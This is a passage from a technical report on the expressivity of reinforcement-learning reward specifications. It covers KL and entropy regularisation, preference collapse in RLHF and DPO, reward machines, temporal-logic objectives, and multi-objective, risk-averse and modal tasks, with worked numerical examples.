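The left side is his total reward from the multiplier. If he lets his shortfall keep growing, the final multiplier also grows, and the last term subtracts more than he can gain. He can gain at most ηB²/2 per epoch by manipulating the updates. Since he could earn the constrained optimum by following the best feasible policy and leaving the multiplier at zero, his main reward falls below that optimum by at most ηB²/2, the same bound as in the theorem. The reward based on Φ removes this incentive. With η = Λ/W and a tally between 0 and W, it equals the reward with moving multipliers minus ηg²/2 at each step.

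Both of these rewards therefore define Alice's task, exactly or approximately, for any agent that can see the extra information and maximises its total reward over a long enough run. The rewards in a convex MDP instead direct the search, while the function f defines what Alice wants. Zahavy and colleagues' title is right in the sense that an algorithm that can maximise rewards is enough to solve the problem. But a new agent given only the last reward from the 70/30 example would learn to take one action every time.

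## Entropy and KL terms: making a stochastic policy the unique optimum

Alice can also keep the reward fixed and change what Bob maximises. If he maximises reward minus a penalty for deviating from a reference policy, a stochastic policy can be his only optimum. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms include such a penalty, usually to keep the agent exploring or to stop it drifting too far from behaviour that already works.

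### The regularised objective

The usual measure of straying is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a policy π and a reference policy π₀, its value in a given state is

D(π‖π₀) = Σ_a π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a))

with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero if the two policies agree in that state, and otherwise positive. A *regularised* agent maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) − β D(π‖π₀) ) ]

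where D is the divergence in the state at step t and the coefficient β > 0 sets the price of a unit of divergence.

If the reference policy chooses uniformly among n actions, the divergence is log n minus the entropy of Bob's choice, so penalising the divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy. Here the entropy is that of his choice of action in each state, whereas the previous section used the entropy of his whole occupancy measure.

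The earlier impossibility result doesn't apply, because the penalty depends on Bob's action probabilities as well as on the action he takes. J is therefore not linear in the occupancy measure and can have a unique maximum in the interior of the polytope.

### A reward for any target policy

Suppose Alice has a target policy π\* that can take exactly the actions the reference can take, but with different probabilities. She sets

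r(s, a) = β log(π\*(a|s) / π₀(a|s))

This reward is positive for actions that the target takes more often than the reference and negative for the others. Averaged over Bob's choices in a state, his reward minus his penalty is

```
β Σ π log(π*/π₀) − β Σ π log(π/π₀) = −β Σ π log(π/π*)
                                   = −β D(π‖π*)
```

The reference cancels, and J(π) is minus β times the expected discounted sum of Bob's divergences from the target π\*. His total is zero if he follows π\* and negative if he departs from it in any state he reaches. The target is therefore his only optimum, up to choices in states he never reaches. This holds for any transition probabilities and discount factor.

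Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, prove a one-step version for an arbitrary reward r. The objective is then a constant minus β times the divergence from the policy

π(a) = π₀(a) e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The extension to many steps is original, but it only requires adding up the one-step results.

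For the 70/30 choice between A and B, let the reference be a fair coin and let β = 1. Alice can use the rewards log 0.7 = −0.357 for A and log 0.3 = −1.204 for B. Adding log 2 to both gives the formula's 0.336 and −0.511, which makes the totals easier to read:

| Probability of A | Average reward | Divergence from the fair coin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.511 | 0.693 | −1.204 |
| 0.5 | −0.087 | 0 | −0.087 |
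| 0.7 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.252 | 0.368 | −0.116 |
| 1 | 0.336 | 0.693 | −0.357 |

The average reward still rises in a straight line towards "always A". The penalty rises faster and faster as Bob approaches "always A" or "always B", so the reward minus the penalty peaks when he chooses A with probability 0.7. With visible Gumbel noise, Alice used the same log probabilities as rewards to get the same split, but here she doesn't need to draw any noise.

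### The reward means nothing without the coefficient

If Alice keeps these rewards but halves β, the odds are squared, and Bob takes A with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845. If she doubles β, he takes A with probability 0.604. An agent with no penalty takes A every time. The reward therefore expresses the 70/30 policy only for an agent with the right reference and coefficient, so Alice has to specify the reward, the reference and β.

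The coefficient also determines how much small reward errors change Bob's behaviour. With β = 1, an extra 0.001 on the reward for A hardly changes it, just as with Gumbel noise. With β = 0.001 and rewards scaled to match, the same error raises the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.86, because an error equal to β multiplies the odds of A by about 2.7. A very small coefficient therefore makes 70/30 the only optimum in theory but leaves Alice with nearly the same problem as a tie.

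An entropy bonus and a KL penalty with a uniform reference differ by β log n at each step, where n is the number of available actions, so they can favour different policies when n varies between states. The workshop robot has two actions in the workshop and one in the yard. Suppose all rewards are zero, β = 1 and γ = 0.9. With a KL penalty, the robot in the workshop stays there with probability 0.5 at each step. With an entropy bonus, an original calculation shows that this probability rises to 0.84, because the robot can earn the bonus only in the workshop, where it has a choice of actions. To bring the probability back to 0.5, Alice would have to subtract log 2 from the reward for each step in the workshop.

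### Actions that should never be taken

If the target never takes an action that the reference sometimes takes, the formula requires a reward of minus infinity for that action, because any finite penalty leaves it some probability. With a fair-coin reference and β = 1, Alice needs a gap of 13.8 between the rewards to reduce B to one choice in a million, and each further tenfold reduction adds 2.3 to the gap. At a gap of 13.8, an agent that acts a million times would still take B once on average. If B is dangerous, she should remove it from the available actions.

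If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite for any policy that takes it, so no finite reward can make Bob try it. The reference must therefore give positive probability to every action Alice might want Bob to take.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) studies a wider family of penalties, the α-divergences, some of which allow the optimal policy to give an action a probability of exactly zero. For α = 2, two actions and a fair-coin reference, the divergence is 2(p − ½)², where p is the probability of A. Its slope stays finite at p = 0 and p = 1, unlike that of the KL divergence. With β = 1, a reward gap of 0.8 in favour of A gives p = 0.7, and any gap of 2 or more gives p = 1.

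With a KL penalty, Alice can make a stochastic policy the only optimum, but she can no longer express most deterministic policies exactly. She also cannot make two different policies both optimal, because a regularised agent has only one optimal policy, except for what it does in states it never reaches. For the task of using each action exactly once, she could make flipping a fair coin in both states the only optimal policy, but Bob would then use the same action twice in half of his attempts.

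*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares formalisms by the policy rankings they can express instead of by single optima. In its regularised objectives, the penalty can be any function of the current action probabilities, with any coefficient, including zero. These objectives and reward machines, whose rewards depend on a finite memory of the past, can each express some rankings that the other cannot.

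### An imaginary adversary

Another way to understand the penalty is as insurance against a wrong reward. Suppose an adversary sees Bob's policy and then subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward for each action, where a negative Δ(a) is an increase. Brekelmans and colleagues show that a KL penalty corresponds to an adversary with the budget

Σ_a π₀(a) e^(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1

in each state. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) The adversary can afford to cut the reward for some actions only by raising it for others. For any Δ within the budget,

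```
Σ π Δ − β D(π‖π₀) = β Σ π log(π₀ e^(Δ/β) / π)
                  ≤ β log Σ π₀ e^(Δ/β)
                  ≤ 0
```

The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. The adversary can therefore reduce Bob's average reward by at most β D(π‖π₀), and does so by choosing Δ = β log(π/π₀). Bob's average reward minus the KL penalty is what he would earn in this worst case.

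In the 70/30 example, the adversary's best response to Bob's optimal policy is to cut the reward for A by 0.336 and raise the reward for B by 0.511, which leaves both at zero. If Bob always took A, the adversary could cut A's reward by 0.693, leaving him with −0.357.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove in general that the regularised optimum is also optimal for the worst-case reward, though it may not be the only optimal policy. In the example, the worst-case reward is zero for both actions, so every policy is optimal for it. Bob has a reason to choose 70/30 only because the adversary would change the rewards if he chose anything else, just as a rock-paper-scissors opponent who can reoptimise would change strategy.

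Brekelmans and colleagues show the same indifference on a grid where an agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the imaginary adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. A larger coefficient protects the agent against larger changes in reward but lowers the total reward it can guarantee.

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) shows that the result also works in the other direction, by starting with a set of possible rewards and deriving the penalty that protects against them.

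*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves a similar equivalence for entropy bonuses. Brekelmans and colleagues object that the budget for an entropy bonus leaves out π₀. With two actions, an adversary who leaves the reward unchanged uses e⁰ + e⁰ = 2, twice the budget, so the guarantee doesn't cover even the original reward. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty with uniform π₀ give the same optimal policy if every state has the same number of actions. They differ in which rewards the policy is guaranteed to be safe against, and the guarantee from the KL penalty is more useful.

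The adversary makes Bob randomise because it responds to his policy. Drawing the reward at random is different, because the draw doesn't depend on his policy. If the draw is hidden from him, Bob still maximises the average reward, as before.

Eysenbach and Levine draw the same distinction between protecting against the worst case and training on the average of many environments. They also trained robots in simulation to push a puck to a goal, then put a barrier in the way. The agent trained without an entropy bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the barrier, while the agent trained with the bonus took many routes and often got round it.

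### How language models use the KL term

A language model assigns probabilities to possible responses to a prompt. If the prompt is the state and the whole response is one action, training it on human preferences is a one-step problem of the kind above. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns a reward from their choices. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring response y₁ to y₂ is

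P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^(r(y₁)) / (e^(r(y₁)) + e^(r(y₂)))

The *Bradley–Terry* model can't represent cyclic preferences. Developers train the language model to maximise r − β D(π‖π₀), where r is the learned reward and π₀ is the model before this stage. The penalty is meant to stop the model from exploiting errors in r.

A language model produces its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the log probability of the response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. The penalty therefore splits into one term per token, and the many-step proof applies without discounting.

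The optimal policy is π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)/Z, a result that Xiao and colleagues credit to Rafailov and colleagues. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

This is the log-ratio reward again, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on this identity. Substituting the formula for r in the Bradley–Terry model cancels the constant, because both responses answer the same prompt. The predicted preferences then depend only on π and π₀, so developers can fit the language model to the comparisons without training a separate reward model.

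### When the majority answer takes over

Some prompts have no single correct answer. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. The Bradley–Terry model represents this as a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.847, the same gap as in the coin example. If the reference gives both responses the same probability, the trained model chooses between them as follows:

| Coefficient | 51% prefer A | 70% prefer A | 90% prefer A |
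|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 50.5% | 60.4% | 75% |
| β = 1 | 51% | 70% | 90% |
| β = 0.5 | 52% | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| β = 0.1 | 59.9% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the proportions. Xiao and colleagues call the near-disappearance of minority answers *preference collapse*, and point out that with β = 0.1 any preference above 70% becomes a probability above 99%. If developers drop the penalty, the model always gives the answer the majority prefers, even if that majority is only 51%. DPO has the same problem, because a model that fits 70/30 comparisons perfectly with β = 0.1 gives A a probability of 99.98%.

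These figures depend on the learned reward being accurate. Xiao and colleagues add that β can help calibrate an inaccurate one. For example, if the reward model overfits its data and doubles every reward gap, β = 2 restores the right proportions. But developers usually choose β to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors, and that value may not preserve minority answers.

The reference model is a second source of bias, and the main concern of Xiao and colleagues. With β = 1, the trained model's odds of choosing A are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds that a person prefers A. If the reference model chooses A only 10% of the time, the trained model chooses it 21% of the time, even though 70% of people prefer it.

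No single β solves this for every prompt. By this report's own calculation, β = 0.28 would raise the 21% to 70%, but on a prompt where the reference already chooses A 90% of the time, it would produce 99.5%. Alice would have to add −β log π₀(y) to the reward for each response y.

With β = 1, that correction turns the KL penalty into an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues also arrive at entropy, but they start from the requirement that the policy reproduce the preferences in the reward model. They prove that among penalties that depend only on a response's own probability, entropy is the only one that meets this requirement, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum.

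### Trying to match preferences in practice

A pure entropy bonus works badly for text because nearly all possible responses are meaningless. Suppose a meaningless response has a reward 10 lower than a sensible one. Each meaningless response is then about 22,000 times less likely than each sensible one, but if there are a million meaningless responses for each sensible one, the model still produces nonsense 98% of the time.

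Xiao and colleagues saw this in OPT-1.3B, a small language model. *Perplexity*, which is lower when text is more predictable to the model, was about 7 after standard RLHF and 2,344 with the entropy bonus. For the larger Llama-2-7B, it rose only from 5.48 to 7.15, but some responses still degenerated into a single repeated word.

They therefore used the entropy bonus only where the reference's probability was above a threshold, and kept the KL penalty elsewhere. To test this, they sampled two responses to each test prompt and measured how far the language model's split of probability between the two diverged from the split implied by the reward model. With β = 1, their method reduced the average divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.17 to 0.89 for OPT-1.3B, using the best threshold for each model.

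Along with this improvement, Llama's average response more than doubled in length and the entropy of its output fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the better match did not make the text more varied. The experiment also does not test whether a small β causes collapse. Xiao and colleagues divided the reward by β before calculating the proportions to match, so a smaller β made the target more extreme as well as the model.

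The measure also compares exact wordings, which may make collapse look more severe than it is. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences per token compound. If one 100-token response has an average token probability of 0.55 and another has 0.5, the first is about 14,000 times as likely. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain why the reference model's preference between two responses was so often close to 0% or 100%.

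Even if a model's probabilities perfectly matched people's preferences between wordings, they might not match the split in people's opinions. Suppose people are evenly divided between coffee and tea, and the model has ten equally good ways to recommend coffee but only one to recommend tea. Matching the preferences between any two wordings requires giving all eleven the same probability, so the model recommends coffee 91% of the time.

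## Tasks that depend on history, risk or several objectives

An entropy or KL term lets Alice ask for a stochastic policy, but the score for each step still doesn't depend on what happened before. In some tasks, whether a step is good depends on earlier steps, on how much reward Bob has already earned, or on how he is doing on several measures at once.

### Recording the first move

No Markov reward on the squares of a grid can express "always move in the same direction" if Bob starts in a random square. A Markov reward can express this task if the state also records his first move. Alice gives him 1 for the first move, whatever it is, and 1 for each later move in the same direction. With γ = 0.9, he earns the maximum of 10 only if he keeps to one direction.

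On a three-by-three grid, the record has five possible values (no move yet, or one of four directions), so adding it to the state turns nine states into 45. Bob can choose a different first direction for each starting square, which gives 4⁹ = 262,144 optimal behaviours. The same number of policies tie without the record, but with it, every optimal behaviour moves in a single direction throughout each run. If Alice also wanted the direction to be the same for every starting square, the record wouldn't help, because it covers only one run.

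A *reward machine* does this kind of record-keeping in general. It consists of a finite set of machine states, a starting machine state, a rule that updates the machine state after each step, and a rule that sets the reward from the machine state and the step. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. At home it can stay or drive to the station, and from the station it drives home. The machine counts the visits:

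| Machine state | Reward per step | After a visit to the station |
|---|---|---|
| No visit yet | 0 | One visit |
| One visit | 1 | More than one |
| More than one | 0 | More than one |

A Markov reward on the car's position can't express the task of visiting once and then staying at home. If that behaviour were optimal, staying at home forever would be optimal once the car had returned. But the car starts in the same position, so never visiting would also be optimal. The paper proves the same result for long-run averages, which a single visit doesn't affect.

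If Bob can see the machine state, he faces an ordinary MDP whose states are pairs of an environment state and a machine state. The earlier limits apply to this larger MDP, so no reward machine can make randomising strictly best.

A machine with a fixed reward rule and no random draw can give Alice her 70/30 split if Bob can't see the machine's state. Suppose Bob repeatedly chooses between A and B, and the machine records his last action, gives a reward of 1 whenever he switches, and adds 0.8 whenever he takes A. If Bob is memoryless and takes A with probability p, his long-run average reward per step is 2p(1 − p) + 0.8p. This is highest only at p = 0.7, where he averages 0.98, compared with 0.8 for always taking A. If Bob could see or remember his last action, he would alternate and average 1.4. (This construction is original.)

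The main drawback of a reward machine is its size. If Bob can visit ten shops in any order, the machine needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states to record which ones he has visited. On a grid of 100 squares, he then has to learn about 102,400 combinations of square and machine state.

### Stating the task in temporal logic

Alice may find it easier to write a sentence about the whole run than to build a machine. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) combines statements about single steps with the words "and", "or" and "not" and four operators: X (at the next step), G (always), F (eventually) and U (until). If p means "the car arrives at the station", the petrol task is

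(not p) U (p and X G not p)

That is, there is a first visit and never another after it. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives shorter examples from standard control problems, such as G *up* for a pole that must never fall and F G *up* for a pendulum that must eventually stay upright. Bob's objective is to maximise the probability that his run satisfies the formula.

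Discounted rewards can't reproduce such objectives in general, because they favour speed. Suppose Alice wants Bob to reach a goal eventually, and gives him a reward of 1 when he arrives. A shortcut reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise traps him, while a safe route always gets there but takes 20 steps. With γ = 0.9, the safe route is worth 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and the shortcut is worth 0.5, so he takes the shortcut. With γ = 0.99 he takes the safe route, but he would choose the shortcut if the safe route took 70 steps.

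Long-run averages avoid this. If Alice gives Bob a reward of 1 for every step after he arrives, the average reward in a run is 1 if he ever arrives and 0 if he doesn't, so his expected average reward is the probability that he arrives. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that a reward machine and long-run averages are enough for every LTL formula. The same machine works for any transition probabilities.

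Suppose the task is to keep returning to the workshop forever. If Alice gave a reward of 1 for each step on which Bob could still do this, he could get the maximum reward without ever going there, because he could always go later. The paper's construction avoids this by choosing loops that satisfy the formula, with a single action in each state. Only a run that eventually keeps to one of these loops gets an average reward of 1.

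### What can be learned in a known time

Even with the right reward machine, Bob may not be able to tell when he has learned enough. For some LTL formulas, no number of steps fixed in advance can guarantee that he will probably have a nearly optimal policy. Yang and colleagues prove that such a guarantee is possible only for formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps, such as "the light is on for the first two steps". It is impossible for "eventually reach the goal" and for "never enter the trap".

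One example has two possible worlds. Bob starts in a state with two actions. In one world, the first action leads to the goal with probability p and the second leads to a trap with probability p. In the other world, the two are swapped. Otherwise, he stays where he is and can try again. If he always takes the action that can lead to the goal in his world, he reaches it with probability 1. If he always takes the other action, he never does.

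Bob learns which world he is in as soon as anything happens. The chance that something happens within N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, he has about a 1% chance of finding out in 10,000 tries, and otherwise he has to guess. More tries would help, but for any number fixed in advance, p can be so small that he will probably still have to guess.

With discounted rewards, the same ignorance barely lowers Bob's expected return. If the reward for reaching the goal is 1, γ = 0.9 and p is one in a million, always taking the right action gives an expected return of only about 0.00001, so Bob is still very close to optimal if he guesses wrong.

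The result is about the worst case, which Alice can avoid if she knows a little about the environment. If she knows that p is at least 0.01, 459 tries are enough for a 99% chance of seeing what the actions do. She could also add a deadline to the task. Without such knowledge or a deadline, Bob can still learn in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives an algorithm that eventually finds an optimal policy by solving a series of discounted problems, but Yang and colleagues' result means that nobody can say in advance how long this will take.

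### Objectives with different discount rates

History also matters if Alice adds up objectives that she discounts at different rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that combining such objectives consistently requires rewards that depend on history. Skalse and Abate describe an earlier version of this result by Pitis, Bailey and Ba, in which the policy that maximises the sum may have to change over time.

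A small original example shows why. At each step, Bob chooses between A, which adds 3 to an objective with discount factor 0.5, and B, which adds 1 to an objective with discount factor 0.9. Seen from the start, the choices are worth:

| Step | A | B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | A |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 | B |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.729 | B |

B remains the better choice at every later step, so Bob should take A twice and then B forever, for a total of 12.6. There is only one state, so no Markov reward can make this the only best behaviour. Alice has to add a clock to the state, or a number that records how much the first objective still counts.

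Without the clock, Bob might work out the best plan at every step as though he were at step 0. He would take A and plan to switch in two steps, then do the same at the next step. He would never switch, so his total would be 6, which is less than half of what he could have earned and less than the 10 for always taking B.

### Several objectives at once

Suppose now that the objectives share a discount factor, and that Alice ranks policies by a rule that depends only on their values V₁, …, V_k under k rewards r₁, …, r_k. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward ranks all policies, including stochastic ones, as her rule does, then some weighted sum w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k does too. Therefore, no Markov reward in that environment can express a rule that no weighted sum matches.

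The proof uses occupancy measures. Two policies with the same values V₁, …, V_k must tie under Alice's rule, so they must also have the same value under the single reward. All of these values are linear functions of occupancy, so by a standard fact of linear algebra, the value under the single reward must be a weighted sum of V₁, …, V_k, up to a constant. Skalse and Abate compare this to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which gives conditions under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

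They apply the result to four rules:

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When one reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first reward, with later rewards only breaking ties | All rewards that distinguish between policies rank them in the same order or in exact reverse |
| Max-min | By the lowest of the k values | One reward always gives the lowest value |
| Count of thresholds | By how many values reach their thresholds | For each threshold, either every policy meets it or none does |
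| Constraint first | By the first value up to a threshold, then by the second | The two rewards rank policies alike, every policy meets the threshold, or none exceeds it |

Suppose action A gives 1 on the first reward only, and action B gives 1 on the second only. With γ = 0.9, a policy that takes A with probability p has values 10p and 10(1 − p). The max-min rule selects p = ½, where the lower value is highest and both are 5. A weighted sum of the two values is linear in p, so p = ½ can't be its only maximum.

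When the rule compares expected values, a coin toss is as good as anything Bob could do with a memory, because every policy with memory has the same occupancy as some memoryless policy. Skalse and Abate suggest that the best choice here may depend on how much of each reward Bob has received so far, but that can't explain the failure under this rule. Memory matters if Alice instead averages the lower of the two totals from each run. By this report's own calculation, the coin toss then scores about 4.1, because in most runs Bob happens to get more of one reward than the other, while strict alternation scores 4.7 every time.

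The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, so a reward may be unable to express a rule's full ranking even when it can express the rule's best policy. For example, suppose three actions have the reward pairs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5), and Alice ranks policies lexicographically. The second action is best, and giving the first reward a weight of 10 makes it the only optimum, with a score of 11 against 10 and 5. But the weighted sum misranks a policy that takes the second action 99% of the time and the third 1% of the time. Alice ranks this policy below always taking the first action, because its average first reward is slightly lower, whereas the weighted sum ranks it above. A large enough weight corrects this case, but the same error still occurs when the third action is taken a smaller percentage of the time.

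Skalse and Abate defend their stricter test by arguing that learning in complex environments rarely reaches the optimum, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. This is a good reason to care about large ranking errors, but it is less convincing for errors as small as this one, which affect only policies that are already close to the best.

### Thresholds on several rewards

Alice can keep the rewards separate and accept any policy that reaches a threshold on each. As Miura's example showed, this can express sets of deterministic policies that a single reward can't, but any policy whose occupancy lies between those of two acceptable policies must also be acceptable.

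Suppose Alice wants Bob to specialise, by taking A at least 90% of the time or at most 10% of the time. Any thresholds on expected total reward that allow both kinds of specialist also allow a Bob who chooses by tossing a fair coin. But Alice can state the task with one reward if she applies a nonlinear function, such as the absolute value, to the expected total. If Bob takes A with probability p, and the reward is 1 for A and −1 for B with γ = 0.9, the expected total is 10(2p − 1). Its absolute value is at least 8 exactly when Bob specialises.

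*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* proves that, given enough rewards, an arbitrary function of their expected totals can express any score on occupancy measures. The proof uses one reward for every combination of state, action and next state. In an environment with ten states and four actions, that means 400 rewards, and few designers could choose a sensible function of 400 expected totals.

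### A lottery

So far Alice has cared only about averages. Suppose she now prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to a gamble that gives 11 or 0 with equal probability, an example from Skalse and Abate. The gamble gives 5.5 on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes it. Economists usually model caution like Alice's with a concave utility function, under which each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of reward, the guaranteed 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 3.32 = 1.66.

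If Bob makes this choice once and the run then ends, Alice can simply replace the payments by their square roots. But this doesn't work when rewards add up over a run. Suppose that he first receives a random windfall and then faces the same choice, and leave out discounting:

| Windfall | Utility of the certain 5 | Average utility of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √5 = 2.24 | ½(√11 + √0) = 1.66 | Certain 5 |
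| 100 | √105 = 10.25 | ½(√111 + √100) = 10.27 | Gamble |

Bob's best choice changes when the windfall passes 10.125. A reward that doesn't depend on earlier winnings can't make him cautious when poor and bold when rich.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all possible runs in the same order by their discounted totals, then one total is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant. The usual risk-averse utilities (square root and other powers, logarithmic, exponential and quadratic) are nonlinear functions of the total, so no Markov reward can reproduce them.

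The lottery's numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that Bob can receive 0, 5 or 11 at any step, and that Alice tries to replace these by new rewards r₀, r₅ and r₁₁. Consider a run that spends 5/11 of its discounted time on the 11s and the rest on the 0s. It has the same total as a run of 5s, so the new rewards must also give the two runs the same total:

r₅ = (5/11) r₁₁ + (6/11) r₀

The new r₅ is therefore 5/11 of the way from r₀ to r₁₁, and Bob still prefers the gamble.

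A run with exactly the right share always exists if γ is at least 0.5. For γ = 0.5, the weights of the steps are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, so Bob can reach any share by writing it in binary and choosing the 11 wherever the digit is 1. For larger γ, the weights shrink more slowly, which gives Bob even more freedom. Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem also holds for smaller γ.

The theorem assumes that every sequence of steps is possible. If the environment is instead a tree, where Bob never returns to a state, and all the reward comes at the end, Alice can transform the totals however she likes, as in the single lottery. Skalse and Abate object that she would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the new reward would fail in a different one. This matters less if she built the environment herself, for example a game with one payment at the end.

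### Adding the winnings to the state

Alice can always express a risk-averse task if the state includes Bob's total so far. Without discounting, she rewards him at each step with the increase in utility, √(new total) − √(old total). These rewards add up to the square root of the final total because the intermediate terms cancel. With discounting, she can divide the reward at step t by γ^t so that the terms still cancel, though the rewards may grow very large.

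The same idea allows goals that no increasing utility function could express, such as keeping a return within a given range. *The syntax and semantics of goals* describes work by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) on "stock-augmented" decisions, which can handle such goals by using a *stock*, a running quantity that carries information about earlier rewards. Their work builds on distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the whole distribution of its return as well as the average.

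A policy's average total doesn't show how often it meets such a goal. Suppose the goal is a total between 4 and 6. A policy that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability averages 5 but never succeeds. Now suppose an agent can collect 1 or nothing at each of ten steps. If it tracks its total, it can collect five times and stop. If the state never changes, a policy that sees only the state, and not the step number or the total, can succeed only by collecting at random. It does best by collecting with probability 1/2 at each step, which succeeds in 66% of runs.

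The stock makes the problem larger, especially with discounting. Ten such steps lead to 11 possible totals without discounting but 1,024 with γ = 0.9, because every pattern of collecting then has a different total. In practice, an agent therefore has to approximate.

### Tasks about what Bob could do

Skalse and Abate's third class is *modal* tasks, which concern what is possible. Suppose Alice tells the workshop robot that it should always be *able* to return to the workshop. It doesn't have to return, but it must never enter a state from which it can't. LTL can't express this task either, because its formulas describe only what happens in a run.

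A modal reward depends on the state, the action and the transition probabilities of the whole environment. In any one environment these probabilities are fixed, so the modal reward is an ordinary reward. But if the dependence on them makes a real difference, no single ordinary reward ranks policies correctly in every environment.

The robot example allows a short original proof for a particular case. Suppose two environments differ only in whether the workshop door locks, and compare staying in the workshop with leaving at once and waiting in the yard forever. Leaving is as acceptable as staying if the door doesn't lock, but worse if it does. Neither policy ever tries the door from outside, so each goes through the same states and actions in both environments. An ordinary reward must therefore give each policy the same total in both, so it can't rank the policies differently.

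To express the task in one environment, Alice has to work out herself which states allow a return. Skalse and Abate think this is contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to specify tasks for environments the designer doesn't know. They outline, but haven't tested, an alternative in which Bob separately learns how well he could return from each state, and his ordinary reward shrinks to zero where he couldn't. The workshop robot would then get no reward while locked out in the yard.

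Such instructions can be more robust than ordinary ones. A robot trained in simulation to avoid states close to danger has a margin for error if the simulation is slightly wrong, whereas one trained only to avoid the danger itself may have none.

### Does "almost no tasks" follow?

Skalse and Abate conclude that Markov rewards can express "almost no" tasks in any of the three classes, but whether this follows depends on how one counts tasks.

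Their own theorem shows that a Markov reward can express any modal task within a single environment. Modal tasks are ruled out only when one reward must work in every environment, and that requirement also rules out tasks that have nothing to do with possibility, such as the earlier ranking of four policies in two states.

For several objectives, the claim is reasonable if every possible rule for ranking policies counts as a task, since weighted sums are a tiny part of all such rules. A related count gives an idea of how fast the expressible fraction shrinks as states are added. Suppose each state has two actions and Bob's choices don't affect the transitions. With two states, a reward function can express 8 of the 24 strict rankings of the deterministic policies. With three states, an original calculation gives 96 of 40,320, or about 0.24%.

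If a task is instead a single best policy, a reward can express every rule whose best policy is deterministic, as the lexicographic example showed. No reward can express rules such as max-min whenever their best policy has to randomise.

For risk-sensitive tasks, the theorem rules out every utility function that is not affine in the total reward, but only if all sequences of steps are possible. It doesn't rule out any utility function when the environment is a tree and all the reward comes at the end.

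These counts don't measure how often designers run into the problem, because designers don't choose rankings or utility functions at random. A ranking that puts thousands of policies in an arbitrary order is inexpressible, but nobody would want it. The examples are better evidence, because a sensible designer might ask for caution about gambles, a guaranteed minimum on each objective or the ability to undo a step.

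### Seventeen ways to state an objective

If Markov rewards are too limited for a task, the designer has to choose another formalism. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, by Subramani, Williams and colleagues, compares the expressiveness of seventeen formalisms, covering all 289 ordered pairs. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of memoryless policies that the other can.

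Several practical formalisms turn out to be incomparable. Reward machines, LTL, long-run averages, regularised objectives and nonlinear functions of an expected total can each express some ranking that none of the other four can. The following tasks separate some of them:

| Task | Can express the ranking | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Never leave the start, with every policy that might leave equally bad | LTL, long-run averages | Markov rewards, reward machines |
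| Rank three repeated actions first, second and third | Markov rewards, long-run averages | LTL |
| Prefer one of two short routes to the same final state | Markov rewards, LTL | Long-run averages |
| Use each of two actions in exactly one of two states | Reward machines, LTL, nonlinear function of an expected total | Markov rewards, regularised objectives |
| Produce a given run with probability at least ½, with no credit for more | Nonlinear function of an expected total | Any score on single runs, averaged |

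The first task suits the workshop robot. Suppose that it leaves with probability α at each step and can never return. A reward of 1 for each step on which it stays, with γ = 0.9, gives:

| α | Discounted value | Long-run average | Probability of never leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 9.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

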